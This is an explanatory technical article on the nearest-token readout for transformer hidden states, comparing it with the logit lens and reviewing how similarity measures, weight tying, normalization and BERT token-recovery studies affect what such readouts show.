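# Reading Transformer Hidden States by Their Nearest Vocabulary Tokens: Method, Findings and Limits

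## Tokens, hidden states and the embedding matrix

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a series of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and changes them layer by layer to compute an output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Each intermediate vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people cannot interpret directly.

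The nearest-token readout is a way to describe such a vector in words. It compares the vector with those the model stores for its vocabulary entries and lists the closest entries. A list such as "doctor", "physician", "nurse" gives a first guess at what the vector represents. The method needs no extra training, only the model's own tables. Following a short text through a model helps show why the method might work and where it might go wrong.

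### From text to vectors

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, uses a separate program, the tokenizer, to cut text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. Unrestricted merging wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they forbade merges between different kinds of character. They made an exception for spaces, so many GPT-2 tokens begin with one. For example, the tokenizer cuts "The cat sat on the" into five tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on" and " the". It cuts a rare word into several pieces, which may mean nothing alone.

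The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries. A description made of nearest tokens can use only those strings, some of which are fragments of words. One word can appear several times in a list because the vocabulary has separate entries for it with and without a leading space or a capital.

Each token has a number, which picks out one row of the embedding matrix, $W_E$. The matrix has $V$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of the vectors inside the model. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, $d$ is 1,600, so $W_E$ holds about 80 million numbers, roughly 5% of the model's parameters. BERT-base, a text encoder described below, has a matrix of 30,522 rows by 768 columns, according to *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes* (2020). Training sets the values in these matrices. The lookup doesn't depend on context,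 so " cat" gets the same row in a children's book and in a veterinary report.

The embedding matrix also ignores order, since the row for " cat" is the same at the second position as at the fiftieth. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector, made of sine and cosine values, to each row. GPT-2 and BERT take the position vector from a learned table instead, and BERT adds a third vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. Many later models use rotary position encoding, which applies position information only inside the attention step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this keeps position information out of the vectors that travel from layer to layer. This matters for the readout because the vector that enters the first layer of a rotary model is a row of $W_E$,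 perhaps rescaled, while in GPT-2 it is a row of $W_E$ plus a position vector.

### Layers and the residual stream

A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for one position after a given layer. The hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is written $h_i^{(l)}$, and $l = 0$ refers to the vector that enters the first layer. For example, $h_2^{(12)}$ is GPT-2's hidden state at " cat" after twelve layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it has 49 hidden states per position and 245 for the five-token example. Each is 1,600 numbers long, the same length as a row of $W_E$, which makes it possible to compare the two.

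A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions: each position computes a query vector, takes the dot product of that query with a key vector from every position available to it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and collects a weighted sum of value vectors. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write:

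$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{(l)}$ that of the feed-forward part. If one applies the equation over and over, the last hidden state turns out to be one long sum:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}\right)$$

For GPT-2 XL, that means the starting vector plus 96 additions. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They say that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and neurons remove information by adding its negative. So the row for " cat" is still formally a term in the sum at layer 48, though by then it may be small relative to the other terms or cancelled by them.

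One more operation complicates the picture. Layer normalization takes a vector $x$, subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and then applies a learned weight and a learned offset to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x} + \beta$$

If $x$ doubles, the result stays the same, because the mean and the standard deviation double too. GPT-2 applies the normalization at the input of each attention and feed-forward part, so the overall length of the stream doesn't affect what those parts receive. This is one reason to think that the direction of a hidden state carries most of what the model uses. Length still has an effect, because an addition of fixed size can change the direction of a long running sum less than that of a short one. Vaswani and colleagues had placed the normalization after each addition, and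 BERT does the same. In these models the stream is a sum that is rescaled at every step.

### From vectors to probabilities

After the last layer GPT-2 normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one vector of length $d$ for each token. This gives 50,257 scores, or logits. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector in $W_U$ with the normalized hidden state. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities:

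$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h_i^{(L)}\right) W_U$$

At the fifth position of the example, a good model puts much of the probability on words like " floor" or " bed". The model also makes predictions at the other positions, so the final vector at " cat" gives a distribution over what follows "The cat". The logit lens, the best-known method related to the nearest-token readout, applies the same final step to an earlier layer's hidden state.

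$W_E$ and $W_U$ both contain one vector per token, so a designer can use the same table for both by setting $W_U = W_E^{\top}$, which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended it for the recurrent networks of the time, where it lowered prediction error and saved parameters. They reasoned that one table might serve both purposes because similar words should have similar vectors in either table. A network should react similarly to synonyms in its input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output.

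Embedding a token and predicting the next one are still different jobs. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can only multiply a token's embedding by $W_U$. At best, it can reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For this reason, they warn against treating $W_U$ as the inverse of $W_E$. With tied weights, this model would give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores are the same dot product. A model with tied weights therefore needs its layers to make the two scores differ.

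Small models tend to be tied and large ones untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. In the Qwen3 family, models of up to 4 billion parameters use one table for both input and output, while those of 8 billion and more use two. The difference is partly explained by savings, since tying removes a larger share of the parameters in a small model. The two tables make up over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small untied model, but only about 9% in Pythia 2.8B. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small models Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied. Because models in the same family can differ, anyone who applies the readout has to check the particular model.

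Checking whether a model is tied matters because the readout uses $W_E$. In a tied model, a row of $W_E$ that lies close to a late hidden state may be a remnant of the input or a sign of the coming output, since the same row is used to embed the token and to predict it. An untied model has separate output vectors, which can point in very different directions from the input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.01 between a token's two vectors in an untied OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, before any alignment of the two matrices.

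### Encoders and decoders

The original transformer, a translation model, had an encoder and a decoder. Attention at each position draws on the whole input in the encoder, but only on the current and earlier positions in the decoder, because the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before it computes the weights. Most later language models keep only the encoder or only the decoder.

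GPT-2 is a decoder that factors the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities, so the target at each position is the next token. For example, when " sat" follows " cat", the hidden state at " cat" has no access to " sat", which the model is trained to predict from that state.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder trained on something like a fill-in-the-blank exercise, such as "The cat ___ on the mat". *Improving Sequence Tagging for Vietnamese Text Using Transformer-based Neural Models* (2020) describes the procedure, which selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special blank token, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. At each selected position, the model uses the words on both sides to recover the original token at that same position, which for the unchanged tokens is the input token itself. The exercise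 sets no target for the final vectors at the other 85% of positions, so their content is a by-product of what helps the model predict the selected tokens.

A decoder's hidden states should therefore move away from the input token and towards the next one. An encoder's training does not favour this shift, though it does not strictly require the hidden states to preserve the input token either.

### Cosine similarity

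To say that a hidden state is "near" a row of $W_E$ one needs a measure. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{k} u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1 although one is twice as long. The similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The original transformer multiplies every input embedding by $\sqrt{d}$, which does not change the cosine similarity between embeddings.

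A cosine of 0.3 may seem small by the standards of two dimensions, but it would be large in 1,600, where the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or 0.025. The baseline for the nearest row is higher because that row is the best match among many. With about 50,000 random rows, even a meaningless vector would have a cosine of around 0.1 with the nearest one. Real embedding rows are far from random, which makes the baseline harder to state.

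### Why a hidden state might resemble a row of the table

The method relies on a vector from the middle of the model pointing in roughly the same direction as the row of some fitting token. This is plausible because the stream starts at a row of $W_E$, with or without position information, and every layer only adds to it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, argues that this makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, and that the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the layers tend to keep the same coordinates. In a tied model, the output step also compares the last hidden state with the rows of $W_E$. Measurements give some support. In GPT-2, *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) found that the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the embedding of the likeliest next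 token rises over the layers. For an encoder, *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) looked up the tokens nearest to the hidden state of "prepare" in a sentence about hot air balloons. After the first layer of BERT-base, they were "prepare", "prepares" and "preparing". After the twelfth, three of BERT's special marker tokens led the list, followed by "preparation" and "readiness", and "prepare" had dropped to tenth place.

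Nothing in the architecture guarantees that hidden states resemble token embeddings. As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vectors at each layer and still compute exactly the same predictions, which would make the comparison with the vocabulary meaningless. Elhage and colleagues add that embeddings occupy a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, leaving the rest free for information that the layers pass to one another, some of it about other tokens in the text. A hidden state may well contain information that no vocabulary token represents, but the readout will still return the nearest tokens. The resemblance therefore has to be measured for each model and layer.

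## How the nearest token is computed, and why similarity measures disagree

The comparison behind the readout is a short calculation. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, applied it to a version of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. With $e_t$ for the row of $W_E$ that belongs to token $t$, and $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary, their formula for the nearest token is

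$$\hat{t} = \underset{t \in \mathcal{V}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{h_i^{(l)} \cdot e_t}{\lVert h_i^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the row, and "argmax" stands for the token that makes it largest. In practice the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one layer and position.
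2. Divide every row of $W_E$ by its own length. One pass per model is enough.
3. Take the dot product of the hidden state with each rescaled row.
4. Divide the results by the length of the hidden state, which turns them into cosines.
5. Sort the tokens by cosine and list the first $k$, with their values.

For GPT-2 XL, the third step takes about 80 million multiplications per hidden state, roughly a twentieth of what the model needs to process one token. Someone who only wants to rank the tokens can skip the fourth step, since it divides every score by the same number.

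*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general scheme that covers both the nearest-token readout and the logit lens. Each candidate description has a reference vector $r_j$. The scheme computes a score $s_j = f(h, r_j)$ for every candidate and returns the descriptions with the $k$ highest scores. In the nearest-token readout, which the paper calls EmbeddingLens, the descriptions are the vocabulary tokens, the reference vectors are the rows of $W_E$, and $f$ is cosine similarity. The logit lens uses the same descriptions but takes its reference vectors from $W_U$ and uses the dot product. The paper's own method, LatentLens, uses cosine similarity, and its reference vectors are hidden states that the model computed for words in about three million image captions.

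A user can choose the matrix and the similarity score independently, for example by combining cosine similarity with $W_U$ or the dot product with $W_E$.

### Three measures, three nearest tokens

A toy model has vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its hidden state is (2, 1), which has length $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

| Token | Vector | Length | Cosine | Dot product | Euclidean distance |
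|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | **1.00** | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| B | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 0.89 | **8** | 2.24 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 0.95 | 4.5 | **0.71** |

The nearest token is A by cosine similarity, B by dot product, and C by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. They differ because the three measures treat vector length differently.

A points in exactly the same direction as the hidden state and is half as long, so its cosine is 1. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths:

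$$h \cdot e_t = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

The factor $\lVert h \rVert$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the order. The dot product therefore ranks tokens by $\lVert e_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$, which favours long token vectors. B is at an angle of about 27 degrees to the hidden state, but it is 3.6 times as long as A, so it has the larger dot product. B would rank above A at any angle up to almost 74 degrees.

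For Euclidean distance it helps to expand the square:

$$\lVert h - e_t \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert e_t \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot e_t$$

The first term is again the same for every token, so the token at the smallest distance is the one with the largest value of $h \cdot e_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_t \rVert^2$, which is the dot product minus a penalty for the length of the token's vector. This value is 1.875 for A, 0 for B and 2.25 for C. The penalty cancels B's large dot product, and C is closest because its vector has about the same length and direction as the hidden state.

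The hidden state's length can change the ranking under Euclidean distance, but not under cosine similarity or the dot product. If the hidden state shrinks to (1, 0.5), the nearest token is A, at distance zero. If it grows to (4, 2), the nearest token is B, at distance 2, ahead of C at 2.55 and A at 3.35. A residual stream often gets longer with depth because the layers add to it, so Euclidean distance could return three different tokens at three layers even if the hidden state's direction never changed. For a very long hidden state, the penalty has little effect and the order approaches that of the dot product. For a very short one, the shortest token vector is nearest almost regardless of direction.

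If all token vectors had the same length, the three measures would always pick the same nearest token. In a trained embedding matrix, the vectors often have fairly similar lengths, with some outliers, so much of the disagreement should involve unusually long or short vectors and tokens that are nearly tied.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used nearest-neighbour lookup to try to identify the input token behind each hidden state in BERT-base. They identified more tokens with cosine similarity than with Euclidean distance, and conjecture that BERT encodes a token's identity mostly in the direction of the vector. BERT rescales its hidden states after every addition, which limits their lengths, so Euclidean distance might do even worse in a model like GPT-2, where those lengths can grow.

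GPT-2 normalizes the input to each attention and feed-forward part, which is another reason to ignore the length of a token's vector. Cosine similarity matches what those parts receive only roughly, because the normalization does more than rescale. At the output step, however, the model computes a dot product with each token's vector, and the vector's length affects that token's probability. A measure of what the model is about to predict should therefore include the length.

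### Where the logit lens differs

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the residual stream. If $F_m$ stands for everything that layer $m$ adds, the model's final logits are

$$z = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h^{(l)} + \sum_{m=l+1}^{L} F_m\right) W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

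$$z^{(l)} = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h^{(l)}\right) W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, since a model might rely on later layers to add much the same vector every time. To compare the formula with the nearest-token readout, it helps to write it out for a single token. Let $w_t$ be the vector of token $t$ in $W_U$ and $b_t$ a bias, a constant that some models add to each token's score:

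$$z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \gamma_k \, \frac{h_k - \bar{h}}{\sigma_h} \, w_{t,k} \; + \; \sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k \, w_{t,k} \; + \; b_t$$

| | Nearest-token readout | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Rows of $W_E$ | Vectors in $W_U$ |
| Length of the hidden state | No effect | No effect, since the normalization divides it out |
| Length of the token vector | Divided out | Scales the token's score |
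| Centering ($\bar{h}$) | None | Yes with layer normalization |
| Learned gain ($\gamma$) | None | Multiplies each coordinate |
| Constants per token ($\beta$, $b_t$) | None | Added where the model has them |
| Result | Cosines from −1 to 1 | Logits or probabilities |

The first row of the table does not apply to tied models such as GPT-2. The other differences remain, so the two methods can still return different lists.

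**Centering** subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries from each entry. The toy hidden state (2, 1) has mean 1.5 and becomes (0.5, −0.5). Its dot products are now 0.25 with A, 2 with B and 0 with C. C drops from second place to last because its two entries are equal, and a vector with equal entries has dot product zero with any centered vector. *further comments*, a file of notes that accompanies the software library TransformerLens, describes centering as removing one fixed direction, in which all coordinates are equal. This is one of two dimensions in the toy example but one of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, so removing it usually has a much smaller effect there. The parts of the model that read the stream through layer normalization never receive this component, but a raw cosine includes it.

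Many models do not center the vector. Llama and Mistral, for example, use RMS normalization, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a gain, with no offset $\beta$.

**The gain**, the learned weight that the normalization applies to each coordinate, can change the order in any of these models. Suppose the toy model skips the centering and has the gain (0.5, 3). Ignoring the division by the root mean square, which affects all scores equally, the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (1, 3). The dot products are then 2.5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so C replaces B as the top token. The cosines are 0.71, 0.32 and 0.89, so C also replaces A as the top token by cosine. Cosine similarity can't undo the effect of the gain, because unequal gains change the direction of the vector.

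The same dot product results if the gain multiplies the token vectors instead:

$$(\gamma \odot h) \cdot w_t = h \cdot (\gamma \odot w_t)$$

The logit lens therefore in effect compares the hidden state with a reweighted version of $W_U$. A coordinate with a large gain affects the prediction more than its raw entries in $W_U$ would indicate, and one with a gain near zero has almost no effect.

**The constants** don't depend on the hidden state. The offset $\beta$ adds $\beta \cdot w_t$ to the score of token $t$, and the bias adds $b_t$, so every token has a fixed advantage or disadvantage. If the rest of the formula gives two tokens nearly equal scores, the constants determine which one ranks higher. The nearest-token readout has no such constants.

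Finally, a cosine depends only on the hidden state and one token, while a probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The probabilities add up to 1 even if no token fits well. They also depend on the size of the scores, which normalization changes. With the raw dot products 8, 4.5 and 2.5, the toy model gives B a probability of 97%. Dividing the hidden state (2, 1) by its root mean square, 1.58, keeps the order the same but lowers B's probability to 88%.

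Papers use different formulas for the logit lens, so the name alone doesn't identify the computation. The original post, *interpreting GPT*, takes activations after the normalization but before the learned gain and offset. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) applies a normalization and then the output matrix for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. *QLENS* (2025) adds an unembedding bias, and the formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies $W_U$ by the hidden state with no normalization. Omitting only the normalization's division changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, unless the formula also adds constants, whose size relative to the rest of the score then changes. Omitting the gain as well can change the top token, as it did in the toy model.

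### Which matrix to use

When a model has separate tables for input and output, a user has to choose between them, and the better choice may depend on the layer. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, built a visualization tool that offers several answers. It displays a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer, and each cell holds the token that best matches the hidden state there. To find that token, the tool divides the hidden state by its root mean square, multiplies it by a decoder matrix and applies the softmax:

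$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}} \; W_{\text{decoder}}\right)$$

The root mean square of the hidden state $x$ equals $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. A token's score is therefore the product of $\sqrt{d}$, the length of the token's vector, and the cosine between that vector and the hidden state. With the embedding matrix as decoder, this is a nearest-token readout in which the lengths of the token vectors still affect the scores. For Llama and Mistral models, the user can also switch on the learned gain.

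The tool has four settings for the decoder. The user can pick the embedding matrix or the output matrix, and Brunello and colleagues report that the first tends to give more interpretable tokens in early layers and the second in later ones. The default setting is a mixture that moves from one to the other with depth:

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_E^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_U$$

In a model with 32 layers, the mixture after layer 8 is three quarters embedding matrix and one quarter output matrix. The fourth setting decodes the hidden state with each matrix separately and keeps whichever token has the higher probability. Brunello and colleagues added it because they often saw the input token and the output token side by side in the same column, through all the layers. They decided against training a separate decoder for each layer, as the tuned lens does, partly because the tool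 would then work only for models with trained decoders.

The mixture, though convenient, makes it harder to tell where a model stops representing the input. At layer 0 the formula uses only the embedding matrix, and at the last layer only the output matrix. The decoder therefore produces some of the shift from input tokens to predicted tokens, and would do so even if the hidden state stayed the same. Row lengths also affect the mixed score, which is a weighted average of two dot products. If the output vectors are much longer than the input vectors, they dominate well before the halfway point. Longer vectors also produce more extreme probabilities, which gives their table an advantage in the fourth setting. Brunello and colleagues support their settings with worked examples but don't measure how often each one gives a fitting token.

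One of the examples is a mistake by Mistral 7B Instruct. The model had to reverse the number 13843234 and wrote 43234381, with the 3 and the 8 in the wrong order near the end. When Brunello and colleagues decoded the output of the feed-forward parts at the position of the error, they found the correct digit, 8, in the fourth-last layer, although the hidden states continued to decode to 3. They then changed the hidden state directly. The tool can take out the component along one token's embedding and put in another's:

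$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where both embeddings have length 1. With 8 in place of 3, the model wrote the two digits in the right order but then added a superfluous 3 at the end. The direction of the embedding evidently had some effect on the output in this case, though a single example can't show how reliable such edits are.

Even after choosing $W_E$ or $W_U$, a user may not have the matrix that the developers trained. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has functions that rewrite a model's weights to make them easier to analyse. The default processing multiplies the gain of the final normalization into $W_U$, subtracts the mean of each row of $W_E$ from that row's entries, and subtracts the average token vector from $W_U$. In a model with layer normalization, none of this changes the predicted probabilities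 because, as the notes in *further comments* explain, the normalization discards the mean of the entries and the softmax gives the same result if every logit shifts by the same amount.

Processing the matrix can change cosine similarities. GPT-2 originally uses one table as both $W_E$ and $W_U$, but the two processed matrices are different, so their nearest tokens can differ too. Subtracting an average vector can by itself reorder the neighbours, because of the geometry of the whole table. A report of nearest tokens should therefore state whether the matrix is raw or processed.

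### The hidden state, the candidates and the length of the list

The hidden state raises a similar problem. Dividing it by its length doesn't change a cosine, but centering it or applying a gain or offset does. In GPT-2, the residual stream vector has had none of these applied, whereas the output of a BERT layer already includes a gain and an offset. The same code therefore compares different kinds of vector in the two models. For GPT-2, it is worth stating whether the input was the raw residual stream or a normalized copy, and whether the copy included the gain.

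Results also depend on which tokens are candidates. Conti and colleagues search the whole vocabulary, while Brunner and colleagues search only the input tokens of the same text, in a collection of 408 examples with 26 to 92 tokens each. The smaller search is a much easier test. A random guess among 58 candidates, the average length they give, is right about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.003% for BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522. If a hidden state at the word "doctor" has moved closest to "physician", and "physician" doesn't occur in the text, the smaller search may well return "doctor" and count as a success, while the full search returns "physician".

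Brunner and colleagues also use different reference vectors, comparing a hidden state with BERT's complete input vectors, which include the position and sentence vectors. Two occurrences of "the" in one text are then separate candidates, and a hidden state can match the right one partly because of its position. Both procedures are reasonable, but a recovery rate from one is weak evidence of the rate to expect from the other.

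Finally, the number of tokens listed matters, because a single token can exaggerate a change. In one of the film reviews that Conti and colleagues examined, the nearest token to the hidden state of "ashamed" was "ashamed" itself after the ninth layer and BERT's separator marker after the tenth. The top five changed much less: both lists contained "ashamed", "shame", "embarrassed" and the separator, and only the fifth entry changed, from "bad" to "poor". Someone who recorded only the first token would see a sudden loss of the word, when it had only swapped places with a token that was similarly near.

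A longer list offers more chances to find an entry that seems to fit. Krojer and colleagues, for example, count a vector as interpretable if at least one of its top five descriptions matches the image. If they used only the top description, their percentages could only stay the same or fall. Printing the cosines next to the tokens helps because it shows whether the first token is much closer than the rest (0.62, 0.31, 0.30) or nearly tied with them (0.31, 0.30, 0.30).

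A list of neighbours is also repetitive, because tokens close to the same hidden state are often close to one another. Brunello and colleagues considered an alternative that removes the hidden state's component along the best token, decodes what is left, and repeats until the remainder is short or a fixed number of rounds is over. With cosine similarity, this procedure would stop after one round in the three-token example, because nothing of (2, 1) remains once the component along A is removed. An ordinary list of three would continue with C at 0.95 and B at 0.89.

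## How long a hidden state stays closest to its own input token

In the film review example, the hidden state of "ashamed" was still closest to the row for "ashamed" after nine of BERT's twelve layers. It's tempting to conclude that the vector had kept the identity of its input token, but that can mean at least three things:

- The token's own row is the nearest row of $W_E$.
- Some calculation can recover the token from the hidden state.
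- The hidden state still mainly represents that token, and the surrounding words only to a lesser degree.

The nearest-token readout tests only whether the token's own row is nearest to the hidden state. If it is, the lookup recovers the token. But a token can be recoverable even if its row is far away. For example, if a layer rotates all two-dimensional vectors by 90 degrees, every hidden state has a cosine of 0 with its own row, but rotating the vectors back recovers every token.

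Saying that a token can be recovered from a hidden state is a weak claim, because two different prompts almost surely give a decoder different hidden states, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text from left to right. At each position it appends each candidate token to the text recovered so far, runs the model, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the given one. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that the SipIt researchers found no two matching states in billions of comparisons on six models. For GPT-2's last layer, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that only one input can be correct and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. So when a study finds that token identity declines with depth in such a model, the information is still there, but simple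 methods recover it less often.

The nearest row may also account for little of the hidden state. If its cosine with the hidden state is 0.3, the component along that row makes up 0.3², or 9%, of the hidden state's squared length. The row is still the nearest if every other row has a lower cosine.

A hidden state hasn't necessarily lost information when its nearest token is no longer its input token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes experiments in which language models received text one character at a time. Comparing the hidden states with the input embedding matrix recovered a substantial fraction of the original whole-word tokens, none of which had been in the input. A test that only checks whether the nearest token matches the input token would count these positions as failures, although the word is a better description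 than the letter.

### Recovering tokens in BERT-base

The standard measurement comes from the 2019 study by Brunner and colleagues, whose 408 texts contain 21,723 tokens. They report the token identity rate, which is the share of positions at which a lookup finds the correct input token:

$$R_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathrm{NN}\!\left(g_l(h_i^{(l)})\right) = x_i\,\right]$$

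Here $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$, NN returns the nearest candidate, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In a direct lookup, $g_l$ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise it is a map that the researchers train for layer $l$.

With direct lookup, hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to about layer 4. After that, the share of tokens recovered fell at a roughly constant rate. A trained linear map did much better, still recovering 93% of the tokens at the last layer using cosine similarity. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units did about as well as the linear map. A single matrix could therefore recover most of the tokens that direct lookup missed. Brunner and colleagues kept all tokens of a text in the same data split, so the maps were not trained on the test sentences.

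The 93% comes from an easier search, limited to tokens from the same text, and the vectors for those tokens included position information. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, while tokens stay identifiable far beyond that. They got similar curves on two other datasets, one of which averaged only 11 tokens per text. None of these results show how often the correct token would be the nearest in the full vocabulary.

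The maps also differed in how well they worked at other layers. The one trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12. The one trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there, and its accuracy rose with almost every step back to an earlier layer. This is probably because the layer-12 map could use only features that last through the final layer, and these are present from the start, while the layer-1 map also used features that later layers change.

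When Brunner and colleagues looked up each hidden state among those of the previous layer, even the direct lookup did well, so a single layer changes a vector's direction only a little, but these changes add up over twelve layers.

### How much of the vector comes from its own token

A token can be recoverable from a vector that mostly reflects other words. Brunner and colleagues found that trained maps could also recover neighbouring tokens from a hidden state, though much less often than the token at the same position. To measure how strongly each input token influences a hidden state, they used gradients, which indicate how much the hidden state changes when an input vector changes slightly. The share of input $i$ in the hidden state at position $j$ is

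$$c_{i,j}^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_{k} \lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

A position's own input token contributed a median of 30.6% to its hidden state after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An equal division among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so the median after the last layer was still about six times an equal share. The position's own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Nouns, verbs and adjectives kept a larger share than determiners and prepositions.

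The trained map failed to recover the input token at only about 7% of positions in the last layer. So at roughly a quarter of all positions, it recovered the correct token even though another token had more influence on the vector. Recovering a token is therefore poor evidence that the vector mainly represents that token.

Context looks much less important under another measure of influence. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of each attention step, including the addition to the stream and the normalization, into a part from the position itself and a part from the other positions, and compared the lengths of the two. In BERT-base, context contributed 18.8% on average, ranging from 1.3% to 61.3%. Attention weights alone would have given 97%, because they leave out the vector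 that the model carries forward unchanged.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute 18.8% to context, while Brunner and colleagues attribute a median of only 30.6% to the token itself after a single layer. Part of the gap comes from how the two methods add up effects. Suppose a token's own effect has length 1 and each of 57 other tokens has an effect of length 0.04. Brunner and colleagues add the lengths, so the others total 2.28 and the token's own share is 30%. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first. If the 57 effects point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and their sum has a length of about 0.3, which makes the context's share 23%. Kobayashi and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward parts and look at one attention step at a time, while the gradients used by Brunner and colleagues cover everything up to the chosen layer. Kobayashi and colleagues see no conflict between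 the results and think their low figure explains why tokens remain identifiable, since each layer mixes in only a little context.

They also offer BERT's training as an explanation. The input doesn't show which of the unchanged tokens the model has to predict, so the best strategy for an ordinary word that fits its sentence is to reproduce it. Training therefore encourages the model to preserve the word or reconstruct it by the last layer.

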